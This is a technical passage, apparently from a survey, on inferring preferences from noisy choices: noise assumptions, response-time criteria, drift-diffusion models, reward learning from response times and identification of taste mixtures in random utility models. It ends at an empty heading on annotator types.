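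A majority of choices reveals the sign of the median difference, whatever the shape of the noise, because the median is positive when more than half of the distribution lies above zero. If the preference is defined as the median difference, an observer who sees enough choices can therefore learn which option is preferred from the majority.

The argument for the mean is that it reflects how much is at stake on each occasion. If the noise consists of real changes in taste and someone has to pick a single option for all occasions, rare but large differences should count for more than frequent small ones. The canteen that could keep only one dish faced this choice, with soup slightly better on seventy days and salad much better on thirty.

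However, the mean makes sense only if utilities on different occasions share a common scale, and choices do not provide one. In the lottery example, each value of α determines utility only up to an arbitrary unit, and the formula m^α happens to give the sure payment a utility of 1 for every α. We could equally give the prize of 20 a utility of 1. The ticket would then always be worth 1/20 and the sure payment 20^(−α). Every choice would stay the same, but the ticket's mean utility would be about 0.05 lower than the sure payment's. Whether the agent prefers the ticket "on average" therefore depends on a convention that choices cannot test. The sign of the median difference does not depend on this convention, because changing the unit cannot turn a positive difference into a negative one.

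Medians have a different defect in that they are not additive. The mean difference between soup and pasta equals the mean difference between soup and salad plus the mean difference between salad and pasta, so means always produce a consistent ranking. But for the diner whose three rankings rotate through the year, the medians form a cycle.

If the noise consists of slips, which statistic reveals the preference is an empirical question. The diner prefers soup to salad by a fixed amount, and misreading the menu raises or lowers the difference the diner perceives. The true amount could be the mean of the perceived differences, their median or neither, depending on how people misread menus.

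### What assumptions about the noise allow

Median-zero noise means that the demonstrator overrates x relative to y as often as they underrate it. Under this assumption, the majority choice reveals the preference for every pair in the data, and transitivity extends the ranking to some pairs outside the data. An observer who sees majorities for soup over salad and for salad over pasta can conclude that the demonstrator prefers soup to pasta. The assumption is testable, because a cycle of majorities would rule it out.

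Symmetric noise is a stronger assumption, under which the distribution has the same shape on both sides of its mean. The mean and the median then coincide, so the two definitions of the preference agree. In paired choices, though, symmetric noise makes no prediction that median-zero noise doesn't also make. Whenever choice probabilities are compatible with median-zero noise, normal noise with a suitable spread for each pair can reproduce them exactly. What symmetry adds is the conclusion that the option with the majority also has the higher mean utility, and paired choices cannot test the assumption on which this conclusion depends. (Response times can provide some evidence about it.)

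Neither assumption constrains how noisy one pair is compared with another. Suppose a diner chooses soup over bread 80% of the time and salad over bread 65% of the time. The diner may still prefer salad to soup. With normal, and therefore symmetric, noise, these frequencies would arise if soup were better than bread by 1 unit with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and salad were better than bread by 2 units with a standard deviation of about 5.2.

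The Fechnerian assumption, that the noise has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, rules this out. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if x beats z more often than y beats z, then u(x) is higher than u(y), even if nobody has compared x with y. An observer can then rank all the options by how often each beats a single benchmark, without knowing the link function. Predicting exactly how often soup would beat salad does require the link function, at least when choices are the only data. But the assumption can fail when some options are much more alike than others, as with the two bicycles and the pony.

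### Error variance and theories of risk

Economists who compare theories of choice under risk face the same issue, since they have to assume something about the noise before they can fit a theory to choices. Suppose a subject chooses lottery A over lottery B 90% of the time. An experimenter then changes both lotteries so that each has a one-in-four chance of being played and otherwise pays nothing. Under expected utility theory, this cuts the utility difference to a quarter. If the noise has the same variance in both pairs, the subject should now choose A only about 63% of the time. If the subject still chooses A 90% of the time, the experimenter has to give up either expected utility theory or the assumption of equal variance. A theory in which people distort probabilities might explain the result, and so might expected utility theory with less noise in the second pair.

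Buschena and Zilberman (2000), in *Generalized Expected Utility, Heteroscedastic Error, and Path Dependence in Risky Choice*, reported a result that depended on this assumption. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise it, the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory when the error variance had to be the same for every pair, but no alternative improved on expected utility once the variance could differ. This finding can't be taken at face value, because Buschena and Zilberman (2008) disclosed in an erratum of the same title that a programming error had produced wrong numbers in the article, some of which affected the interpretation of the results.

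A later experiment shows a similar sensitivity to the link function. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*, had 100 students in Greece make twenty choices between lotteries, and excluded 16 who failed a comprehension check. They compared expected utility theory with rank-dependent utility, in which people weight outcomes by distorted probabilities. One of their models let each theory account for a share of the choices. Expected utility theory's share was about 14% when the link function was the normal curve and about 85% when it was Luce's formula.

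The reversal is smaller than it looks, because about 85% of the choices came out as risk averse and the rest as risk seeking under both link functions. The main change was in which theory accounted for the large group. The two theories coincide when people do not distort probabilities, and Drichoutis and Lusk found almost no distortion when they fitted rank-dependent utility on its own. The estimates of risk aversion from the single-theory models also hardly depended on the link function. The data could therefore barely distinguish the theories, and a small change in the assumed noise was enough to change which one was favored.

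Wilcox, in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, identified another problem with equal error variance. Under that assumption, a person with a higher estimated risk aversion is not always more likely to choose the safer lottery. The proposed remedy, contextual utility, divides the utility difference in each pair of lotteries by the utility gap between the pair's best and worst prizes, so pairs with a wider gap have more noise. It improved the fit of every model that Drichoutis and Lusk tried. It also changed the share of choices accounted for by expected utility theory to about 32% with the normal curve and 6% with Luce's formula.

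In *Models of Stochastic Choice and Decision Theories*, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna combined seven theories of risky choice with five models of noise and found that the ranking of the theories depended on the model of noise. All seven fitted much better with some models of noise than with others. Choices can therefore count against a combination of a theory and a noise model, but seldom against the theory alone. The exception is when majority choices contradict the theory. If the subject in the example had mostly chosen A from the original pair and mostly B from the modified one, no median-zero noise of any variance could have reconciled those choices with expected utility theory.

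### Recovering a preference from finite data

The jury theorem assumes that the observer can ask the same question many times. Many sets of options are too large for this. For example, there are infinitely many lotteries over three prizes, but an experiment can include only finitely many pairs, most of them only once. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, proved that an observer can still recover the whole preference in the limit, without knowing the link function or how often the subject makes mistakes.

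In their model, an experimenter draws pairs of options at random and the subject chooses once from each. The subject may make mistakes, and the probability of a mistake can depend on the pair in almost any way, as long as it stays below one half. The experimenter then considers a class of candidate preferences, such as all those that satisfy expected utility theory, and picks the candidate that contradicts the fewest choices.

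The true preference tends to match the most choices because any other candidate matches fewer choices, on average, on the pairs it ranks differently. Suppose the subject follows their true preference 70% of the time on every pair. The true preference then matches 70% of choices, while a rival that ranks 10% of the pairs the other way matches 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. With enough choices, this difference can be distinguished from random variation. The errors average out across different pairs rather than across repetitions of one pair, which relies on the assumption that a single preference from the class covers all the pairs.

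Chambers and colleagues need several conditions for this result. The experiment must be able to draw options from every region of the set, and it must almost never draw a pair between which the subject is indifferent. The candidate preferences must also be locally strict, which means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. This excludes preferences with thick bands of indifference, including the one that is indifferent between all options, which no choice could contradict.

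The class of candidates must also be closed, meaning that a sequence of candidates cannot converge to something outside the class. Chambers and colleagues show that recovery can fail without this condition, even for a subject who makes no mistakes. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the subject prefers larger numbers. Consider a rival utility function that gives option 0 a utility of 1, falls steeply to zero at a small number 1/k, and then climbs back to 1 at option 1. If the experiment never offers 0 itself, all the subject's choices fit this rival once 1/k is smaller than every number on offer. As the experiment grows, the experimenter can keep picking rivals with ever smaller 1/k. The estimates then converge to a preference that is indifferent between 0 and everything else, so the experimenter never learns that 0 is the worst option. When the subject does make mistakes,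 a class that is too flexible can also lead the experimenter to treat the mistakes as part of the preference. Several standard classes are closed, including discounted utility over time if there are fixed limits on how fast the utility of consumption can rise.

The number of choices needed depends partly on how flexible the class of candidate preferences is. A standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of pairs for which every possible pattern of choices fits some candidate. If this dimension is finite, as it is for expected utility theory, the number of choices needed is at most proportional to 1/r², where r is the smallest loss of agreement among candidates that differ from the true preference by more than the tolerated amount. If the subject is right 51% of the time instead of 60%, r falls by a factor of ten and the bound rises by a factor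 of a hundred, as in the jury theorem.

An analyst who recovers the correct ranking can still fail to recover a utility function. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) describes an analyst who estimates the preference exactly at every stage, but represents it with utility functions in which the differences between alternatives shrink as the data grow. These functions converge to a constant, which represents indifference between all alternatives. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale of utility so that the differences do not vanish in the limit.

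One method expresses the value of each option in units of the goods themselves. The utility of a basket of two apples and eight oranges, for example, is the number t for which the person is indifferent between that basket and t of each fruit. Chambers and colleagues proved that utility in this form converges to the true one when the analyst picks the function that agrees with the most choices. The conditions are stricter than for recovering a ranking. The probability of a correct choice must stay above some fixed level greater than one half, even for options that are almost equally good. This excludes the logistic and normal models, in which this probability falls to one half as the utility difference shrinks. Also, either the candidate utilities must share a limit on how steeply they can change, or the preference between two baskets must stay the same when both are scaled by the same factor.

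The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of goods rises. With two goods and a limit on steepness, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many choices, and with five goods it takes 1,024 times as many. These figures come from an upper bound, so the actual error may shrink faster. The recovered utility also doesn't show how strongly the person feels, because it depends only on which baskets the person finds equally good.

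These theorems need much weaker assumptions about noise than the usual logistic and normal models, but they still assume that the subject chooses the better option more often than not. In the lottery example, the estimate would rank the sure payment higher because 60% of people take it. The assumption fails on some pairs in the example where people get 80% of easy questions right but only 40% of hard ones. With 70% easy questions and 30% hard ones, the true preference matches 68% of choices. A rival that agrees with it on the easy questions and reverses it on all the hard ones matches 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%, so if the class of candidates contains this rival, more data will favour it over the true preference.

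A narrower class of candidate preferences can correct the error. The rival gains six percentage points of agreement by reversing all the hard questions, and loses 0.6 points for each 1% of all questions that it reverses among the easy ones. If every candidate that reverses the hard questions must also reverse easy ones that make up more than 10% of the total, the true preference matches more choices than any of them. The answers to the hard questions then depend on the theory that defines the class instead of the majority of choices, so they are only as reliable as that theory.

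## Response times as evidence about the noise

A single choice shows only the sign of the realized utility difference. The response time also carries information about its size. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that an observer who records response times can sometimes infer a preference without assuming anything about the shape of the noise.

### Easier choices are faster

People choose faster when the choice is easier, a relationship psychologists call the chronometric function. Dashiell found it in 1937 for choices between colours, which depend on personal taste, and Moyer and Landauer found in 1967 that it holds even when people decide which of two numbers is larger. Later experiments cited by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people choose faster between lotteries, and between sums of money at different dates, when the estimated utilities are further apart. Unlike the experiment with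 numbers, these experiments relied on utilities estimated by assuming logistic noise, so their evidence depends on the kind of assumption that response times are supposed to replace.

People spend the most time on the choices that matter least to them. The usual explanation is that it takes longer to discover that two options are almost equally good than to notice that one is clearly better.

### The criterion for a revealed preference

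In the model of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, each occasion produces a utility difference. Its sign determines the choice and its size determines the response time, with larger differences giving faster choices. The observer needs to know only that the relationship between size and time is decreasing and the same on every occasion, not its exact form.

Suppose a diner picks soup within two seconds at 30% of lunches and salad within two seconds at 5%. Two seconds corresponds to some unknown difference in value, s, so soup was better by at least s at 30% of lunches and salad was better by at least s at 5%. By repeating this for other times, the observer can compare the two sides of the hidden distribution at every distance from zero, starting with the largest differences.

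The first theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues says that x is revealed preferred to y if, by every moment t, the demonstrator has chosen x at least as often as y. If x is strictly ahead at some moment, the preference is strict. Let p be the probability of choosing x, and let Fx(t) and Fy(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that take no longer than t. The condition is then

p × Fx(t) ≥ (1 − p) × Fy(t) for every t.

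If the demonstrator chooses each option half the time, y choices must be at least as slow as x choices throughout the distribution of response times. If they choose x 70% of the time, y choices can be somewhat faster, because Fy(t) can be up to 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as large as Fx(t).

The proof follows from a formula for the mean. If V is the realized difference in favour of x, its mean is the integral, over all sizes s from zero upwards, of

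P(V ≥ s) − P(V ≤ −s).

The condition on response times implies that this expression is never negative, so the mean cannot be negative either. In a random utility model the mean is u(x) − u(y), so x is at least as good as y.

### The lottery example again

In the lottery example, the agent bought the ticket only 40% of the time, although the ticket had the higher mean utility. When the ticket was better, it was often much better, so the agent should buy it quickly. The table shows what an observer would see if the response time in seconds were 1 divided by the size of the utility difference.

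| Time limit | Ticket, share of all occasions | Sure payment, share of all occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17% | 0% |
| 1.5 seconds | 23% | 23% |
| 2 seconds | 26% | 37% |
| 5 seconds | 34% | 53% |
| None | 40% | 60% |

The ticket is ahead at first and the sure payment is ahead later, so the criterion reveals no preference. The observer does not wrongly conclude that the agent prefers the sure payment, but also does not learn that the ticket has the higher mean utility. A different decreasing relationship between size and time would change when the sure payment overtakes the ticket, but not whether it does.

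The criterion could never have favoured the ticket directly, because it also requires x to be chosen more often overall. So it can confirm a majority or be inconclusive, but it can overturn a majority only indirectly. For example, if majorities favour soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup, and response times confirm the first two, transitivity implies that soup is preferred to pasta, despite the third majority.

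Response times also help with the choice of utility scale, on which the ticket's higher mean depended. If choices that take equally long involve equally large differences in utility, response times can show whether the sure payment or the prize of 20 should have a utility of 1 on every occasion, which could not be determined from choices alone. If it is the prize, the sure payment's advantages are larger than the ticket's, so the agent would choose the sure payment faster as well as more often, and the criterion would favour it.

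An observer who believes the noise is symmetric loses little by using this more cautious criterion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it always recovers the correct preference from unlimited data if the noise is symmetric and response speed depends on utility differences as the model assumes. The criterion also works for many kinds of asymmetric noise.

### Predictions for pairs that nobody has compared

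With stronger assumptions, response times can extend the ranking to new pairs. Suppose again that a diner chooses soup over bread 80% of the time and salad over bread 65% of the time. Under symmetric noise, these frequencies don't determine whether the diner prefers soup or salad. The second theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues shows how response times can determine this preference.

Let m be soup's mean advantage over bread. Because the noise is symmetric around m, differences below zero are as common as differences above 2m. Bread wins 20% of the time, so soup wins by more than 2m another 20% of the time. These are the fastest soup choices, and they make up 20/80, or a quarter, of all soup choices. The response time that separates this quarter from the slower soup choices therefore corresponds to a difference of 2m.

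For salad against bread, the corresponding share is 35/65, or about 54%. If the diner makes the fastest quarter of soup choices within two seconds and the fastest 54% of salad choices within one second, salad has the larger mean advantage over bread. The diner therefore prefers salad to soup, although soup beats bread more often than salad does. In general, the share is (1 − p)/p, where p is the winner's choice probability. Comparing average or median response times instead could give the wrong answer.

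The third theorem predicts exact choice probabilities if the noise is Fechnerian, meaning that it has the same symmetric distribution for every pair. Suppose the diner now chooses soup over bread 90% of the time and salad over bread 80% of the time. On half of all occasions, salad beats bread by more than its mean advantage. These occasions account for the fastest 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of salad choices. If the slowest of these choices takes three seconds, that response time corresponds to salad's mean advantage over bread.

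The observer then checks how often the diner chooses soup over bread within three seconds. If this happens on 69% of all occasions, soup's realized advantage over bread exceeds salad's mean advantage over bread 69% of the time. Since the noise is the same for every pair, soup should beat salad 69% of the time. The logistic link function gives the same prediction, because odds of 9 for soup over bread and 4 for salad over bread imply odds of 2.25 for soup over salad. The observer doesn't have to choose a link function, because a different noise distribution could change the share of choices made within three seconds, and the prediction would change with it.

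These predictions are easy to test by offering the new pair. In the published version of their paper (2021), Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their methods to experimental data and reported "remarkable prediction accuracy".

### Drift-diffusion models

Psychologists often explain the link between speed and ease with the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, evidence starts at zero and accumulates until it reaches a threshold, +b for one option or −b for the other. The utility difference v sets its average direction and speed, and random fluctuations push it up or down along the way. If the fluctuations have a standard size and the threshold is constant,

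p(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)) and mean time = (b/v) × tanh(bv),

where tanh is a curve that rises from −1 to 1, and the mean time is b² when v is zero. The choice probability is the Bradley–Terry formula with an inverse temperature of 2b. For b = 1, the model gives these values:

| Utility difference | Probability of choosing the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
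| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between the last two rows, the choice probability barely changes but the mean time falls by almost half. Response times could therefore help with Davidson and Marschak's example of the five and six cents.

Response times can also help distinguish strong preferences from careful choice. Ann picks soup over salad 90% of the time, and Ben picks it 60% of the time. If their thresholds are the same, Ann's preference is 5.4 times as strong, and she should take about 74% as long as Ben on average. If their preferences are equally strong, Ann's threshold is 5.4 times as high, and she should take about 22 times as long on average. Both predictions assume that the evidence fluctuates equally for Ann and Ben. Without that assumption, their preferences again lack a common unit.

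With a constant threshold and a fixed utility difference, the two options have identical distributions of response times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that real data contradict this prediction, and that in tasks with a right answer, errors are often slower than correct answers. Models in which the threshold falls over time can explain slow errors, because later choices then rest on less evidence. The criterion from the first theorem recovers the correct preference whether the threshold is constant or falls over time.

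### Impulses, reading time and differences in speed

Impulsive choices are a serious problem for these methods. Suppose a diner prefers salad but grabs the soup at the front of the counter within a second at 55% of lunches, and otherwise thinks for a while and takes salad. Among choices made within any given response time, soup is more common than salad, so the criterion implies that the diner prefers soup. Observing more lunches would make the observer more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

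Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that their model can include impulses that affect particular pairs, because it lets the noise differ from pair to pair. But the model assumes that the noise averages zero and that fast choices reflect large utility differences, and the impulse violates both assumptions. We can detect lopsided noise from response times, but we cannot tell from them whether what the diner perceives matches, on average, what the diner values.

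Reading time is less of a problem for the first theorem than for the second and third. A fixed delay shifts all the response times equally, so it doesn't change the comparison between the options. An option that is ahead at every moment also stays ahead under random delays, including those from distraction, provided that the delays are unrelated to the choice. But large random delays can hide a crossing like the one in the lottery example, which weakens the protection against lopsided noise. The second and third theorems compare times across pairs, and a pair of long texts takes longer to read whatever the utilities are.

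The theorems also apply when each choice comes from a different person. A revealed preference for x then means that x has the higher average utility, but this inference can fail if people differ in speed. If 60 people mildly prefer soup and decide quickly, while 40 strongly prefer salad and decide slowly, soup may be ahead at every moment even though salad has the higher average utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can allow for differences in speed if those differences are unrelated to preferences. Researchers rely heavily on this assumption whenever they use response times to compare strength of preference between people, as Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) do for group preferences in surveys in *Who Likes It More?*

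### Response times in reward learning

Each pair usually appears only once in a reward model's training data, so several researchers have tried to learn the strength of preferences from response times instead of choice frequencies. Most assume a drift-diffusion model with a constant threshold.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, study a system that has a limited amount of a person's time in which to find the option that person likes best. The system chooses which pairs to ask about, and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. If we score each choice as +1 or −1, the drift-diffusion formulas imply that

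average choice / average time = v/b.

This makes estimating the weights an ordinary linear regression. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, adding response times made the system consistently less likely to pick the wrong option. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when preferences were weak. Subtracting the time needed to take in the question from the total response time made little difference.

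Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend the idea to neural networks and to data that the system did not choose itself. Their method starts with rough estimates of the rewards and the expected response times, then fits the final rewards in a way that is insensitive to small errors in those estimates. They prove that, for linear rewards, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with response times grows only polynomially. This is because choices become almost certain long before response times stop changing, as the table above shows. The method also did better on about 500,000 image comparisons, but an existing reward model supplied the true preferences and a drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times.

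Li and colleagues also simulated people with drift-diffusion models, fitted to data from real participants. Both sets of results therefore show how much response times help if people behave as the model assumes, but they do not test whether people behave that way.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for recovering average utility from anonymous people who each answer only once. The method turns each answer into a number whose sign shows the choice and whose size is larger for faster answers. The paper proves that only one smooth weighting of response times makes the expected value of this number equal the utility difference v, whatever v is. The average of the numbers then converges to the average utility difference even if people have different preferences, provided they all share the same threshold.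 The method estimates that threshold mainly from the fastest answers, which are also the most likely to be accidental clicks or impulsive choices.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, averaged the results, and then tried to recover this average from samples of up to 5,000 choices with the names removed. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the recovered estimate and the average put the same relative weight on money and delay. The similarity reached about 0.998 with response times and levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 without them. The improvement is small, and because the average came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices, the test shows agreement with that model rather than with independently measured utilities.

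*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to new people from examples in their input. It proves that such a model cannot adapt correctly to every new set of preferences from comparisons alone. It also proves that response times remove this obstacle if people make decisions according to a drift-diffusion model and several annotators share the same preferences.

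*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on a weaker assumption. It ranks comparisons by speed within groups, such as all the comparisons by one annotator, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger utility differences. Grouping by annotator avoids comparing a slow annotator's times with a fast annotator's, but it also discards information about whose preferences are stronger, which Echenique and colleagues need to estimate average utility. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match a standard Bradley–Terry model.

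Kaufmann and colleagues also tested measured response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. Response times were not a useful signal of preference strength there, even though the method compared times only within each annotator and grouped texts by length. This may be because the annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities of the answers and justify their choices, all of which added to the recorded time. A dataset with a simpler task might give a better result, but Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models do not record response times.

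On MultiPref, the same method worked better when it ranked comparisons by how far four annotators agreed than when it used response times. Ranking by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. This agreement is a choice frequency based on four choices, so in this dataset asking several people the same question revealed more about preference strength than timing their answers did.

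## Recovering the mix of tastes in a population

If people have very different tastes, a single utility scale may describe none of them. An observer can instead try to recover the mix of tastes, meaning the share of people who hold each ranking of the options. This would show, for example, which groups would be worse off if a canteen dropped a dish.

### Random utility as a distribution over rankings

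In a random utility model, noise affects a choice only by changing the order of the options. With finitely many options and no ties, the model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over complete rankings. For each choice, a ranking is drawn at random from this distribution, and the chooser takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. The rankings can belong to different people or to one person on different days, like the diner whose three rankings rotate through the year. The model does not treat slips separately, so a diner who picks up the wrong tray counts as having a different ranking at that lunch.

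Every such model implies regularity: adding an option to a menu never raises the choice probability of an option that was already there. When a dish is added, some people who chose soup may switch to it, but nobody switches to soup, because anyone who ranks soup first on the larger menu also ranks it first on the smaller one. An observer can test regularity without knowing the link function, and experiments have found violations.

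### The Block–Marschak conditions

With three options, any frequencies that satisfy regularity fit some mix of rankings, but with four, regularity is not enough. Suppose 50% of people choose soup when the only other dish is salad. This falls to 40% if the canteen adds pasta, to 40% if it adds curry instead, and to 20% if it adds both. These frequencies satisfy regularity, but no mix of rankings can produce them. Anyone who gives up soup when both dishes are added prefers at least one of them to soup, and would have given up soup if only that dish had been added. Each dish alone draws away 10% of people, so together they can draw away at most 20%, but here they draw away 30%.

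The Block–Marschak conditions generalise this argument. For an option x on a menu A, let q(x, A) be the share of rankings that place x above everything else in A but below everything outside A. If p(x, B) is the probability of choosing x from menu B, then

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) p(x, B),

where the sum covers every menu B that contains A, and |B| is the number of options in B. In the example, the share of people who rank pasta and curry above soup, and soup above salad, would have to be 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1. A share can't be negative.

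Henry Block and Jacob Marschak introduced these conditions around 1960, and Falmagne proved in 1978 that they are sufficient. If q(x, A) is never negative and the choice probabilities on each menu sum to 1, some distribution over rankings produces the frequencies exactly. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) summarises a later proof by Samuel Fiorini, which treats rankings as routes through a network. Everyone starts at the full menu and removes their favourite option, then their next favourite, until nothing is left. Each complete route is a ranking, and q(x, A) is the share of all people who reach menu A and then remove x. If none of these shares is negative, they can always be divided among complete routes.

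Falmagne's theorem requires choice probabilities from every menu. For paired choices among three options, *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that the "triangle inequalities" play the same role. They require p(a, b) + p(b, c) + p(c, a) to lie between 1 and 2, because any ranking agrees with one or two of the preferences a over b, b over c and c over a. The diner with rotating rankings has each preference two thirds of the time, so the sum is 2, the upper limit. A cycle of 70% majorities could not come from any mix of rankings, because its sum is 2.1. For more than three options, Doignon and Saito consider a manageable list of conditions on paired choices out of reach.

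### Different mixes with the same frequencies

Even if some mix fits the data, it may not be the only one. Let abc stand for a person who ranks soup (a) over salad (b) over pasta (c). In an office, half the people are abc and half are cba. In a school, half are bac and half are cab. If people choose only between two dishes at a time, every pair splits 50/50 in both places, because each half has the other half's ranking in reverse. But salad is everyone's second choice in the office, so nobody there would choose it from the full menu, while half the people in the school would.

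Choices from the full menu solve this problem. With three options and data from every menu, the mix is always unique. For example, if 70% of people choose soup over salad, but only 45% choose soup when pasta is also available, the difference of 25% must be people who rank pasta first, soup second and salad last.

With four options, data from every menu may not be enough to recover the mix. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) analyses an example that Peter Fishburn gave in 1998. Let d be curry, and suppose the office is now half abcd and half badc, while the school is half abdc and half bacd. In both places, soup and salad each get half the choices whenever both are on the menu. If only one of them is available, everyone takes it. If neither is, pasta and curry get half each. The two populations have no ranking in common, but their choice frequencies are identical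 on every menu.

They differ in which preferences go together. In the office, people who prefer soup to salad also prefer pasta to curry, but in the school they prefer curry to pasta. Suppose both canteens sell one ticket for soup on Mondays and pasta on Fridays, and another for salad on Mondays and curry on Fridays. Everyone in the office can buy a ticket for both dishes they prefer, but in the school each ticket includes only one of the dishes its buyer prefers.

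In Fiorini's network, everyone in this example reaches the menu of pasta and curry after removing soup and salad in either order. The frequencies show how many people arrive by each route and how many leave by each route, but not how many take each combination of routes. Turansick proved that when the data cover every menu, uniqueness fails only in this way. A mix is unique unless it contains two rankings that place the same group of options at the top but order both that group and the remaining options differently.

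Luce's formula gives every ranking some probability, so with four or more options, the choice frequencies it produces always fit more than one mix of rankings. The utilities in the formula are still identified once the analyst fixes their zero and unit. But an analyst who uses them to infer which preferences tend to occur together relies on the assumption of independent noise.

### Limiting the possible rankings

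An analyst can make the recovered mix unique by ruling out some rankings in advance. *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2025) calculates how many rankings the analyst can allow. With four options, the menus provide 17 independent frequencies, one from each of six pairs, two from each of four triples and three from the full menu. A mix of k allowed rankings has k − 1 free shares, so the frequencies can determine a mix of at most 18 of the 24 rankings. With n options, the limit is (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 2.

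| Options | Possible rankings | Most an analyst can allow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

With nine options, staying below the limit requires the analyst to rule out more than 99.5% of rankings before seeing any data. Even then, the mix of tastes may not be unique, since Fishburn's example needs only four rankings.

This can be reasonable when people differ in a single trait. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) gives the example of expected utility maximisers who differ only in risk aversion. In the earlier lottery example, the agent bought the ticket whenever the risk parameter α was above 1, which was 40% of the time. If the sure payment were 2 instead of 1, the agent would buy the ticket only when α was above about 1.3, which is 10% of the time. An observer who saw both frequencies could infer that α lies between 1 and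 1.3 on about 30% of occasions, and could recover the rest of the distribution by varying the sure payment further. This method does not require a common utility scale across occasions, but it assumes that the agent never slips, because a slip would look like a change in α.

### Expected utility over lotteries

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices between lotteries can reveal a much richer mix of tastes. If everyone maximises expected utility, only one distribution of preferences fits the choice frequencies, however people's utilities for the prizes differ. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for the case when the prizes are sums of money.

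Suppose there are four prizes, the smallest with utility 0 and the largest with utility 1, and let u and v be a person's utilities for the two in between. Compare the prize with utility u to a lottery that gives the largest prize with probability t and the smallest otherwise. A person prefers the prize to the lottery if u is greater than t. By varying t, an observer can find the distribution of u in the population, and the distribution of v in the same way.

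These questions do not show which values of u and v go together. Suppose half the people in a town have u = 0.2 and v = 0.6, and the other half have u = 0.4 and v = 0.8. In a village, half the people have u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, and the other half have u = 0.4 and v = 0.6. Then u has the same distribution in both places, and so does v. But a coin flip between the two middle prizes is worth 0.4 to half the townspeople and 0.6 to the rest, while every villager values it at 0.5. If the alternative is a 45% chance of the largest prize, half the townspeople and all the villagers take the coin flip.

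For any weighted sum of u and v, people's choices between a suitable pair of lotteries show what share of them have a sum below a given level. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all these sums determine the joint distribution of u and v, much as a medical scanner reconstructs a solid object from its shadows in many directions. This method doesn't work in Fishburn's example because ordinary dishes, unlike lotteries, can't be mixed in any proportion into a single option.

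### Beyond expected utility

Expected utility theory often fails to describe people's choices. In the Allais paradox, for instance, many people reverse their preference between two lotteries when only a part common to both changes. Lin therefore examined whether uniqueness still holds in theories that allow such reversals.

Choice frequencies also reveal the mix of tastes in a population under Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, in which a prize can count for less if it is better than the lottery's overall value. The theory adds one number per person to expected utility, and the frequencies determine the joint distribution of this number and the person's utilities.

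Uniqueness fails in the wider class of betweenness preferences, which require only that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. Lin's counterexample has two types of people who agree on which lotteries are exactly as good as the middle prize, but rank other lotteries differently. If the types exchange their rankings of all lotteries worse than the middle prize, as in Fishburn's example, every choice frequency stays the same.

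In weighted expected utility theory, each prize has a weight as well as a utility, and the mix of tastes is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. Lin concludes that the number of parameters alone probably doesn't determine whether a theory allows a unique mix, and leaves open what does.

Choice frequencies cannot always show whether the people in a population maximise expected utility. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) gives an example in which none of them do, yet a population of expected utility maximisers could produce exactly the same frequencies. A good fit is therefore only weak evidence that individuals maximise expected utility, though a bad fit shows that some do not. The people in the example disagree about which prizes are better, so it does not carry over directly to sums of money.

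### Several choices by the same person

Richer data can replace some of these assumptions. If everyone reports a complete ranking, the observer can count how many people hold each one. In Fishburn's example, the observer only needs to ask each person to choose between soup and salad and then between pasta and curry. The answers show which preferences go together, as long as each person's ranking stays the same between questions. If a single diner draws a new ranking independently at every meal, linking the choices across meals adds no information.

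Lin's earlier paper shows that linked choices can also help with lotteries. When there are three prizes and people may disagree about which prizes are better, the joint frequencies of choices from three pairs of lotteries determine a mix of weighted utility preferences, while ordinary choice frequencies don't.

### Hidden types of annotator

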